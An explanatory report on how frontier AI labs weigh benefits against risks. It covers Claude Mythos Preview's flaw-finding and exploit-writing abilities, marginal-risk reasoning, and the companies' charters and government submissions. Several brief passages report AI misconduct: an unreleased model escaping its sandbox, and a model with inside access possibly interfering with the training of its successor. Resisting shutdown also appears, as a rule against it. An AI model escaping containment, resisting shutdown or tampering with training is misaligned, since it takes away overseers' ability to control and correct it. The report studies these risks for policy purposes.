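# How frontier AI labs justify building capabilities that carry serious risks

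## What would count as a justification for building a risky capability?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. The best-known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These companies warn that their models could contribute to catastrophes, but keep building them because they expect the good to outweigh the harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the company assesses and limits severe risks, includes the aim that the benefits of its models exceed their downsides "from the perspective of the world at large". Testing a statement like that requires a rule for comparing benefits with harms and a standard for stating the benefits.

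A capability is something a model can do, whether or not its developer lets users do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, also uses the term to cover how competently the model does it. A dual-use capability can be used for both beneficial and harmful purposes, and finding flaws in software is a clear example. Any large program contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider crash the machine or take it over. A defender who finds such a mistake repairs it, while an attacker writes an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Both find it the same way, by reading the code, guessing where it might break, and running tests until it does.

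In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that it found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. The thousand runs that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $20,000 in total. Epoch AI, a research group, distinguishes finding flaws from exploiting them, and a model can be much better at one than the other. Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 found flaws in the Firefox web browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview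 for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

### Why capabilities arrive together

A single training run gives a model many capabilities at once, so labs do not choose them one by one. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper last updated in April 2025, describes two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict each next word in an enormous body of text. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on smaller, selected datasets. Most core capabilities come from pre-training. A model that predicts the next line of a computer program well must have learned a lot about programming, and the same training run also covers chemistry, law and everything else in the text.

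Given an amount of computing power and data, developers can predict how good a model will be at guessing the next word, and its average score across many tasks also rises fairly smoothly as those inputs grow. They cannot reliably predict which specific new capabilities it will gain. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to find and exploit software flaws, and that these skills followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. A lab that trains a model to program better will therefore probably also make it better at finding flaws, and may not learn how much better until the model exists.

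This complicates any justification, because a lab can point to the value of the whole bundle when the question is about one dangerous item in it. The justification depends on how much of the good would disappear if the lab left that item out. Moonshot AI, a Chinese lab, provided some evidence in October 2026, when it removed cybersecurity material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model before making the model available for download. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), the model scored 81% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, against 90.5% for a version without the filtering, and Moonshot says the filtered model kept its general coding skill. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), so the filter removed 9.5 points of a 57.5-point rise.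 Labs can therefore shape the bundle, but at least with this method, most of the hacking skill remained.

### The points of decision

Even so, a lab has at least six points at which it can choose. The first is what data to train on, and Moonshot filtered its data at this point. The second is what to train for. Developers reward a model for some outputs and penalise it for others, and reversing the reward can reverse what the system is used for. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how researchers took a system that designed non-toxic drug molecules and changed it to reward toxicity. Within six hours, it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents.

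Once the model exists, the lab decides whether its own staff and automated systems may use it. Outsiders see little of this internal use, though it carries its own risks. A model with wide access inside an AI company could interfere with how the company trains and tests the next one. The lab may then choose a restricted release, giving the model or capability only to approved users. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven partner organisations and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, and chose not to make it generally available. By October 2026 Anthropic was offering security professionals three tiers of access to its strongest models.

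Open release can mean letting anyone use a model that stays on the lab's own computers, or publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download and alter. The choice affects what the lab can do at the last point of decision, when it considers withdrawing the model. A lab can switch off a model it hosts or tighten the filters around it, but it cannot recall published weights, and users can remove their safeguards more easily, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out.

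A reason that is good enough at one of these points may not be good enough at the next. The argument for Project Glasswing was that defenders needed a head start. That supports giving the model to the people who maintain operating systems and browsers, but not publishing the weights, since attackers would then get the model at the same time as defenders.

### Three kinds of reason

Labs give three kinds of reason for going ahead, often in the same paragraph, and each needs its own evidence.

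One justification is that the capability directly benefits people outside the company. Anthropic makes this argument for using Mythos Preview to repair critical software. The evidence would be outcomes that someone can trace to the capability, such as repaired flaws or treated patients.

Another justification is that the company does good by staying at the frontier. A leading lab can study the strongest models, set an example to competitors and speak to governments with some authority. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and responsible ones would lose the ability to do safety research. This reason could in principle justify a capability that helps nobody directly, because it depends on what the company does with its position and whether that changes anything.

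The remaining reason is that the added risk is small because others are building the same thing. This lowers the benefit a lab needs to show but is not itself a benefit, and it holds only if rivals would produce an equivalent model without being prompted. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models.

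### The basic comparison

Absolute risk is the total expected harm from a model after safeguards, regardless of what other developers do. Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, so an unlikely disaster still counts in proportion to its severity. Marginal risk is the harm the model adds to what other available models and tools would cause anyway. Counterfactual benefit is the good that happens only because this developer built the capability, or built it sooner.

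With these terms the basic comparison is short. A lab has a case for going ahead if

To justify building a risky capability, a lab would need to show that building it would add more expected benefit than expected harm, compared with what would happen if the lab did not build it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab is deciding whether to release a flaw-finding model. If it does, defenders will use the model to prevent 500 serious break-ins over the next year. If it does not, a rival's model will arrive some months later and defenders will prevent 350. The counterfactual benefit of release is 150 break-ins prevented. Suppose also that attackers using such models will carry out 300 break-ins if the lab releases and 200 if it holds back, so the counterfactual harm is 100 break-ins. The lab passes, with a ratio of three to two. If it had compared the full 500 with the extra 100, it would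 have reported five to one. That ratio is wrong because it excludes the harm that rivals' models would have caused anyway but includes the benefit they would have delivered anyway. A lab has to apply the same assumptions about its rivals to both benefit and harm.

A comparison that uses the same baseline on both sides can still go wrong in several ways, including the choice of baseline. Williams and colleagues list four in use: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. The earlier date usually gives the larger figure for added risk, because it leaves out what AI models have contributed since then. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of developers' policies, finds that they don't consistently specify which kind of baseline they use. Anthropic's policy uses both kinds.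 Its threshold for help with novel biological weapons gives a world with only the best models of 2023 as an example baseline, while its definition of marginal risk analysis refers to the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose.

The harms to be weighed are also somewhat broader than marginal risk. They include the effects of what the lab's action leads others to do, for instance if a release pushes a rival to rush out its own model. A small added risk can also come on top of a total that is already large. If many developers each add a little risk, and each measures from where the last one stopped, absolute risk climbs without anyone reporting a large increase. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) both describe this as a "boiling frog" effect. Readers can't see this effect if a lab reports only the risk it adds. However, total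 risk is harder to estimate because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge.

A lab also has to name the period its comparison covers, because the result could be negative over one year and positive over ten. Carlini and colleagues, for example, expect defenders to gain more than attackers from models like Mythos Preview in the long run, but say attackers could have the advantage at first if labs release them carelessly.

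Finally, "if it does not act" should refer to the lab's best alternative, which is seldom to do nothing. If restricted release would prevent nearly as many break-ins as open release and enable far fewer, then open release is not justified, even though it is better than not releasing the model at all.

### What a precise benefit claim must state

Someone has to state a capability's benefit before anyone can weigh it against the risks. A benefit claim is a developer's statement that a model or capability does or will do good for people outside the company. For the claim to be useful in that comparison, the developer has to specify what the outcome is, how large it is, who gains, by when, compared with what, what evidence supports the claim, and which capability the outcome depends on.

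Claims about a capability's benefits range from general to specific. On the web page that introduces its safety policy, Anthropic writes that AI "could accelerate scientific discoveries, revolutionize healthcare, enhance our education system". Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 security bugs that it fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in total that month, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

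| The claim must state | Anthropic's sentence | The Firefox sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Broad fields, no particular result | Security bugs repaired |
| Size | None | 271, of which Mozilla rated 180 high-severity |
| Who gains | Society in general | People who use Firefox |
| By when | No date | April 2026 |
| Compared with what | Nothing | Monthly fixes in 2025 |
| On what evidence | None | Mozilla's security advisories and a sample of its bug reports |
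| Which capability | "AI" | Finding flaws, with Mythos Preview inside Mozilla's own testing system |

Anthropic's sentence includes no quantity that could go into the comparison, and the company could have written the same sentence if it had never trained a model that writes exploits. The claim may well turn out to be true, though, and no one would expect measurements in the opening lines of a web page.

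The Firefox sentence does much better but still has gaps. Its comparison with 2025 overstates the model's contribution, because Mozilla had also changed other things. It had built an automated bug-hunting system, first with Opus 4.6, and was already fixing 60 to 70 bugs a month in February and March 2026. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Of the 423 bugs fixed in April, outsiders reported 41, and roughly 70 more came from other AI models or older techniques. The counterfactual benefit of Mythos Preview is the number of bugs it found that the same system would have missed with an older model, and Mozilla did not publish that number.

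The number of bugs fixed is also only an indirect measure of what users care about, which is preventing attacks. Mozilla explains that a single high-severity bug is usually not enough to break into Firefox, and that it does not generally build exploits to check which bugs an attacker could use. Still, counting fixed bugs is far better than counting discovered ones. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found.

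The question about capability matters most for a dual-use skill. Mozilla needed a model that could find a bug and produce a test case that triggers it. That is a step towards an exploit, but well short of the finished attacks that made Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The Firefox figures are therefore good evidence for the value of finding flaws. They support building the ability to write exploits only to the extent that a lab cannot train one skill without the other. Opus 4.6, which Mozilla had already used to find serious bugs, was good at finding flaws but very poor at writing exploits.

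## What do the labs' charters and principles promise?

Most frontier labs have published a short statement of purpose, called a charter, a mission or a set of principles. A company can usually rewrite its statement when it likes, but the statement is still an obvious place to commit to weighing benefits against harms. A lab could state there how far benefits must exceed harms, who decides, and what would make the company stop. Google comes closest to stating how far benefits must exceed harms. OpenAI once named a condition for stopping but has left it out of its newer statements.

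### OpenAI's Charter and its successors

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI writes that its primary fiduciary duty, meaning its obligation to put someone else's interests first, is to humanity. It justifies building the technology by arguing that advocacy alone would be insufficient, so the company has to be at the cutting edge. OpenAI makes this argument for staying at the frontier without comparing the benefits of AGI with the risks.

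In the Charter, OpenAI also promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It would settle the details case by case, but gave as a typical trigger a rival that was more likely than not to succeed within two years.

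The pledge includes a probability and a time limit, which is unusually precise for a charter, but it leaves OpenAI itself to judge whether a rival is value-aligned and how likely it is to succeed. The pledge also applies only if OpenAI is losing a race to a careful competitor.

In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, published a new statement, *Our principles* (2026). It keeps the same mission and lists five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It omits the old pledge to stop competing, as Desmarais pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*. The closest thing to that pledge is Altman's statement that he expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". This could apply even when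 OpenAI is in the lead, so it is broader in one respect than the old pledge. But Altman only predicts such periods. He doesn't commit OpenAI to pausing or say what would trigger a pause.

OpenAI has not openly withdrawn the pledge either, so it is probably best described as dormant. The Charter stayed on OpenAI's website. Altman promises to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change, but he does not mention the Charter or explain what happened to its most specific commitment. The public policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) published in June opens with the new principles rather than the Charter.

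OpenAI had also reworded the mission statement in the tax form that US nonprofits file each year. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, compared all the versions. For 2022 and 2023, the mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". For 2024, it was only to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, noted that OpenAI had dropped both the safety wording and the clause about financial return. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, argued that the change will make it hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety. Gioino quotes OpenAI's reply that the words and approach changed "to serve the same goal".

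The new wording closely follows the mission sentence of the 2018 Charter, so the loss of "safely" is a smaller change than it looks. But the Charter goes on to promise safe AGI and safety research and includes the pledge to stop competing, while the tax form has none of these. Losing the clause about financial return may matter more, because it named an interest that was not supposed to influence OpenAI's decisions.

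In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) set three goals for OpenAI: an automated AI researcher, faster scientific and economic progress, and a personal AGI for everyone on Earth. They compare AI with electricity, which they credit with part of a 23-year rise in average lifespan and a rise of about 50% in average income by the end of the twentieth century. The essay gives no figures for the benefits of AI itself. They also want an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown of frontier development when safety needs time to catch up, but they don't say what OpenAI would do until such an organisation exists.

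OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026 by Altman and his co-authors, gives human empowerment as the reason both for continuing to build AI and for capping how far superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) may outstrip people. A cap on capability is a new kind of commitment for OpenAI. But a value that supports both building and limiting AI can't settle when to do which, so the commitment's effect depends on where OpenAI sets the cap.

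Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Neither the Charter nor the April principles name an escape as a reason to pause. The decision fits Altman's prediction that OpenAI would sometimes have to solve safety problems before continuing. It shows that a company can pause without a written rule requiring it, but not that OpenAI would do so again.

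### Google's balancing test

Google wrote its first AI principles after a dispute about military work. The company had joined a Pentagon project that used AI to help weapons systems identify targets. Dozens of employees resigned in protest, and Google decided not to renew the contract, according to Fortune (2018).

Google then published seven principles, calling them "concrete standards" that would govern its research and products. Under the first, it would proceed where it believed that "the overall likely benefits substantially exceed the foreseeable risks and downsides". This is a balancing test, and "substantially" makes it stricter than requiring only that benefits exceed harms, though Google didn't say how much stricter. The invented flaw-finding model from earlier, whose release prevents 150 break-ins and causes 100, would meet the looser requirement, but nobody outside Google could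 say whether it would meet Google's.

Google also listed the factors it would consider when a technology had harmful uses, including whether the technology was unique or more generally available, which is close to asking about marginal risk. It did not promise to discount benefits that were already available elsewhere, so its ratio of benefits to risks could be too high.

The 2018 principles ended with four kinds of application that Google would not pursue:

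- technologies likely to cause overall harm, where Google would accept a material risk only if the benefits substantially outweighed it
- weapons, or other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

Google removed this list in February 2025. Google's *Responsible AI* explained that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that countries were competing for leadership in it. It argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other things. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported that when asked about the change, a spokesperson referred to a blog post that did not mention the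 old promises.

Google still weighs benefits against risks, but its wording has changed since 2018. Under the heading "Bold innovation", *Our AI Principles* lists among the company's activities developing and deploying models "where the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". The 2018 version said that, where there was a material risk of harm, Google would proceed "only" where the benefits substantially outweighed it. The current version omits "only". ConductAtlas' *Deploy models where benefits outweigh risks*, a record of company terms that captured the sentence in September 2026, interprets it as a commitment to deploy only in such cases. That is the natural reading, but the current wording describes what Google does rather than setting a condition, so it binds the company less.

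Google also still aims to align its work with principles of international law and human rights. It dropped its promises about weapons and surveillance, which were the easiest for an outsider to check. A journalist can find out whether Google is building a targeting system, but would need Google's estimates of a model's benefits and risks to check whether the benefits substantially outweigh the risks. The principles don't require Google to publish any such estimates.

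Google's explanation is partly convincing, because a list of forbidden applications is harder to apply to one model that does thousands of things than to separate systems built for each use. But a company with general models still chooses which contracts to sign, so Google could have kept its promise about weapons as a rule about its customers.

### The other developers

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have a legal duty to balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of people its conduct affects. Its stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains in the long run. The law doesn't specify how much weight directors must give each of these interests. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty, so people harmed by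 a model could not. Anthropic's explicit aim that benefits exceed downsides is in its safety policy, and its main argument for working at the frontier is in the essay *Core Views on AI Safety*.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, asks in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) how anyone can be sure that superintelligence "will do much more good than harm", and who makes that assessment. He writes that people should reject a technology that fails to help humanity prosper, but he does not answer either question. He proposes building systems with limited autonomy for particular fields such as medicine, which he expects to deliver almost all the benefits without the most extreme risks. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reported that Microsoft would give up some capability in return for control.

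If the design worked, it would change the comparison, because a lab could leave out the dangerous capabilities and keep the valuable ones. Suleyman's own examples leave it unclear whether a lab could do this. One is an AI companion that helps everyone learn, act and be productive, which is not a narrow field. Another is MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that coordinates general-purpose language models, including OpenAI's.

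In September 2026 Microsoft followed with a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct. Its "single overriding objective" is that humans keep meaningful control over AI so that it can help them live healthier, happier and more productive lives (quoted in Tilo, 2026, *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI*). *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) lists several red lines that neither users nor business customers could override. Microsoft's models must not supply exploit code, help with weapons of mass destruction, or resist shutdown by authorised people. The company opened a six-week consultation on the draft and plans to use a revised version from 2027.

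These rules are far easier to check than a mission statement, since a tester can ask a model for exploit code and see whether it complies. But they govern only a model's behaviour, not its capabilities. Microsoft could fully follow the rule on exploit code and still train a model that would be very good at writing such code. The red lines don't require the company to show that such a model was worth building.

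Meta offers much less on risk. In his July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, Mark Zuckerberg promises everyone an AI that helps them pursue their own goals. He acknowledges "novel safety concerns" and writes that Meta will have to be rigorous about them and careful about what it chooses to open source. He then argues that a free society requires empowering people as much as possible. He doesn't say how Meta would decide what to do when empowering people conflicts with keeping them safe.

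Zuckerberg contrasts his plan with those of unnamed rivals who, he writes, would automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity living on a dole. But Altman and Pachocki also promise everyone a personal AGI, and Suleyman promises everyone an AI companion. If three companies are building roughly the same thing, the benefit each adds beyond what the others would provide is much smaller than the benefit it advertises. That added benefit would have to come from arriving sooner, costing less or working better, and none of the three companies estimates it.

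xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, gives its purpose as understanding the universe. That names a gain in knowledge, but not who would be better off or what risk would be acceptable. Two leading Chinese developers are briefer still. DeepSeek describes its aim as unravelling the mystery of AGI with curiosity and a long-term view, and Moonshot as finding the best way to convert energy into intelligence. Neither slogan mentions a benefit to anyone. Moonshot nevertheless filtered hacking material out of its training data in 2026, which is a reminder that a company's statement of purpose can be a poor guide to what it does about a particular capability.

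The table sets the statements side by side.

| Statement | Benefits named | Balancing test | How strict | Who judges | What would make the company stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Charter, 2018 | AGI that benefits everyone | None | Not applicable | OpenAI | A careful rival close to AGI |
| Altman, April 2026; Altman and Pachocki, June 2026 | Science, growth, personal AGI | None; caution when uncertain | No threshold | OpenAI, with a wider role for democratic processes | Possibly unsolved safety problems, or an international slowdown |
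| Google, 2018 | Health care, energy, transport and others | Yes | Benefits "substantially exceed" risks | Google | Failing the test, or an excluded application |
| Google, 2025 | Scientific breakthroughs, economic progress | Yes | Benefits "substantially outweigh" risks | Not stated; in practice Google | Failing the test |
| Anthropic, corporate purpose | Long-term benefit of humanity | Directors must balance interests | No ratio | The directors | Nothing specified |
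| Suleyman, 2025 | Companions, medicine, clean energy | Posed as a question | "Much more good than harm" | Left open | Failure to help humanity, with no procedure |
| Meta, 2025 | Personal empowerment | None | Not applicable | Meta | Nothing specified; it may withhold some models from open release |
| xAI | Understanding the universe | None | Not applicable | Not stated | Nothing specified |
| DeepSeek and Moonshot | None | None | Not applicable | Not stated | Nothing specified |

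### How precise are the central sentences?

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. This meets two of the seven requirements for a precise benefit claim. It names the beneficiaries, and the Charter defines the capability, though AGI is broad enough to include every dangerous skill as well as the useful ones. The mission doesn't specify an outcome, the size of the benefit, a date or a comparison, and it includes no evidence.

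OpenAI's mission is also unclear about who must benefit from AGI. If every person must end up better off, almost no technology in history would meet that standard, since some people lose their work or are harmed by accidents. If humanity only has to gain in total, the mission could succeed while leaving hundreds of millions of people worse off. OpenAI's talk of sharing the gains widely suggests a standard somewhere in between, which the company has not specified.

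Meta's promise of a superintelligence "that helps you achieve your goals" also identifies who gains and roughly what they would use. But the outcome is whatever each user wants, so there is no common result to measure. The promise also doesn't separate good uses from bad ones, since a model that helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers is helping that person achieve a goal. A benefit defined this way rises almost automatically with capability, and the harm to other people has to be counted separately.

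Suleyman is more exact about energy. He predicts cheap and abundant renewable generation and storage before 2040, with AI playing "a big part in delivering it" through routes such as better batteries and more efficient grids. He gives no price or quantity. More importantly, he doesn't say when cheap renewable power would arrive without AI, so even if the prediction comes true, we won't know how much of the result to credit to Microsoft. He also notes that data centres are driving up demand for electricity. A proper estimate of AI's contribution would subtract the power it consumes.

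The same essay shows that a company can do better by giving a figure that readers can dispute, which they can't do with a promise to benefit humanity. Suleyman reports that MAI-DxO reached 85% on difficult published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while human doctors reached about 20% at most and ordered many more expensive tests. The comparison is somewhat unreliable because he also puts the pass rate even for experts in the low single digits. Correct diagnoses of published cases also don't show that the system makes patients healthier.

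### Is broad wording a fault?

The case for broad wording is that a charter sets a direction and has to last. Nobody in 2018 could have listed the capabilities of a 2026 model, and a rule based on the fears of its time may become outdated. In 2019, for example, OpenAI hesitated to release the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, over a worry that Altman now calls misplaced. A charter that had made that worry a permanent rule would have held back harmless models for years. National constitutions similarly set out broad principles and leave the details to ordinary law. Google says its own principles inform narrower policies in this way, including its framework for severe risks.

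Critics say this test is too loose for anyone to fail. Ebrahim's complaint about OpenAI's boards is one version of this criticism. The Decoder made another, arguing that the April principles also serve to justify OpenAI's business decisions. Altman does explain the company's enormous purchases of computing power by its belief in universal prosperity, but he could have used the same principle to defend buying half as much, by arguing that the money would do more good elsewhere. The principle of adaptability is a further problem because it allows OpenAI to revise the other four.

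Both defenders and critics of broad wording can find support in the record since 2018. Google's rules on weapons and surveillance lasted less than seven years, and OpenAI stopped repeating its pledge to give way after eight. The broad statements about benefiting humanity remain. Defenders can argue that this is why charters shouldn't contain specific rules. Critics would have predicted that the specific rules would be the ones to go, because they could have lost Google a defence contract and OpenAI the race to AGI.

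Changing circumstances explain only some of the vagueness, because a company can leave its goals broad and still be exact about procedure. It could name the people who decide whether benefits outweigh risks, require them to write down their reasons, and promise to publish an explanation whenever it drops a commitment. It could do all of this without predicting what a model will be able to do. Altman has already promised to publish such explanations, and the Charter's pledge to stop competing would be a good place to start.

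## What do the labs tell governments and investors?

A lab that has honestly weighed benefits against risks should give much the same account to the public, governments and investors, even though its incentives differ with each. Labs address their charters to everyone and ask for nothing in them, but when they write to a government they usually want something, such as cheaper electricity or fewer rules. When they sell shares, investors can sue them for failing to disclose a risk.

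In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what an AI Action Plan should contain. President Trump had already set the goal, to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", so respondents had reason to emphasize benefits. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google replied, along with think tanks, business groups and news publishers.

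### Benefits and figures in the 2025 submissions

OpenAI (2025) told the White House that it was building AI to bring more scientific discoveries, better healthcare and education, and improved productivity. The many figures it gave don't measure those outcomes. More than 400 million people were using ChatGPT, and 1,500 scientists from the national laboratories had come together to use OpenAI's tools. The price of a token, the small piece of text by which labs charge, had fallen about 150-fold between early 2023 and mid-2024. OpenAI also cited surveys to show that parents see economic opportunity in AI. In the first, by Pew, more than seven in ten American parents said they expect today's children to be worse off financially than their parents, which may be a reason to want growth but isn't evidence that AI will bring it.

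OpenAI came closest to a quantitative case for building larger models in what it called a scaling principle. It wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. OpenAI also believes that "the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential in nature". If value grew only exponentially with intelligence, it would grow as a fixed power of the resources. If it grows faster than that, it must eventually exceed the cost, and a lab could justify almost any level of spending.

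The argument depends on how value grows, but OpenAI offered no data on that and didn't define the unit of intelligence needed to test the claim. It also didn't ask whether the harm a model can do might grow in the same way.

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) called AI's potential "nearly unlimited" and said AI was already showing how it could revolutionise healthcare, speed up science and transform the economy. It supported this with one of Google's own blog posts, a news article about the Nobel Prize that Google DeepMind researchers shared for predicting protein structures, and a McKinsey report on the economics of generative AI, but quoted no figures from them. The prize is good evidence that AI can advance science, but the researchers won it for a specialised system, so it doesn't show that a general-purpose model, with all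 its other capabilities, was needed.

Google (2025) did give a number three weeks later, in a letter about copyright to a UK parliamentary committee. It put the benefits of AI to the UK at up to £400 billion by 2030 and argued that reforming the copyright framework would help the country get them. For a committee considering copyright, the useful figure would have been the part of the £400 billion that depends on changing the law.

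Anthropic (2025) was more specific about the technology than about its benefits. It expected "powerful AI" as soon as late 2026 or 2027, and defined this as systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, work on a task for days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment. It named tax processing, veterans' healthcare and the backlog at the Social Security Administration as areas where the government might see gains, but didn't estimate their size.

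All three companies were more precise about what they needed, giving figures that an official could check. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures and complained that federal security approval takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three in the private sector. Anthropic projected that training a single frontier model would need about five gigawatts of power by 2027. Google cited a projection that global power demand from AI data centres would rise by nearly 40 gigawatts between 2024 and 2026.

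### Risks and requests

Anthropic was the only one of the three to describe a danger in its own product. It told the White House that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the month before, showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to support parts of biological weapons development. It also warned about cyberattacks and the theft of models. It said much less about models that act against their developers' wishes. The security proposal closest to that risk was a study of how to keep enough control over highly agentic models, which carry out long tasks on their own.

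OpenAI mentioned cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks in a list item saying that the government could share tools and classified intelligence about them with companies. The models it described as dangerous were those of DeepSeek, its Chinese competitor. It wrote that the Chinese government could force DeepSeek to manipulate its models, and that these models were more likely to explain how to commit identity fraud. Google acknowledged that bad actors can misuse AI, and wrote in the next sentence that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks".

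The companies' requests differed most on exports, testing and state law. OpenAI and Google both wanted pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Faster permits, tax credits, loans and government guarantees | 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, with faster permits | Permit and transmission reform, help with investment risk |
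| Copyright | Protect training on copyrighted work as fair use | No request | Keep fair use and exceptions for data mining |
| Chip exports | Keep controls on China, remove limits for more friendly countries | Tighten controls, including on the H20 chip made for China | "Balanced" controls that burden US cloud companies less |
| Testing | Voluntary partnership with the government | Build government testing capacity; require tests if the evidence supports it | Standards developed with industry and allied countries |
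| State law | Pre-empt rules on frontier model security for companies that take part | No request | Pre-empt state laws on frontier models |

Anthropic's requests follow from the risks it named. If models can help people make weapons, it makes sense to test them, guard them against theft and keep advanced chips from adversaries. But Anthropic also stands to gain from stressing these dangers, since export controls slow down its Chinese competitors and it had asked for government help with security.

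The administration published its plan in July 2025. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the faster permits and noted that many of the recommendations matched the company's own, but still pressed for strict export controls and transparency standards. In a further submission about energy in October, OpenAI (2025) argued that building more capacity to power AI would make energy generation more efficient. That may be true, but the saving would have to be set against the electricity that the new data centres use.

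### OpenAI's position in 2026

In 2025 OpenAI asked for protection from state rules on frontier models and gave California's SB 1047 as an example. By June 2026, in its public policy agenda, it put safety first among its priorities and called the risks of frontier models a matter of national security. It endorsed New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 53, which is later and less strict than SB 1047. It described all three as requiring public reporting on catastrophic risks and protection for whistleblowers.

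OpenAI also wanted Congress to require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, to evaluate the most capable ones. The year before, OpenAI had called for a purely voluntary arrangement. The new proposal places the duty on the agency, but doesn't specify whether companies would have to submit models before release or hold them back after a bad result. OpenAI still wanted federal law to pre-empt state laws, but only once a comprehensive federal framework was in place.

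OpenAI promised to pay its own way on energy so that its data centres wouldn't raise other people's electricity prices. The agenda doesn't mention China or ask for changes to copyright law, two subjects that took up much of the 2025 submission.

The benefits were no better measured than before. OpenAI reported that as many women as men use its tools and that more of its users earn under $100,000 than over it. These figures help show who might benefit, but not what they gain.

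### What Anthropic tells investors

In the United States, a company files a Form S-1 before it first sells shares to the public. Investors can recover losses if the form misstates an important fact or omits one needed to keep it from being misleading. Sincere opinions are harder to challenge in court than statements of fact, and the legal protection that listed companies have for forecasts doesn't cover a first sale of shares. The lawyers who draft an S-1 therefore have good reason to list more risks and to qualify claims about benefits with "we believe" or "potentially".

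Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section at 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing.

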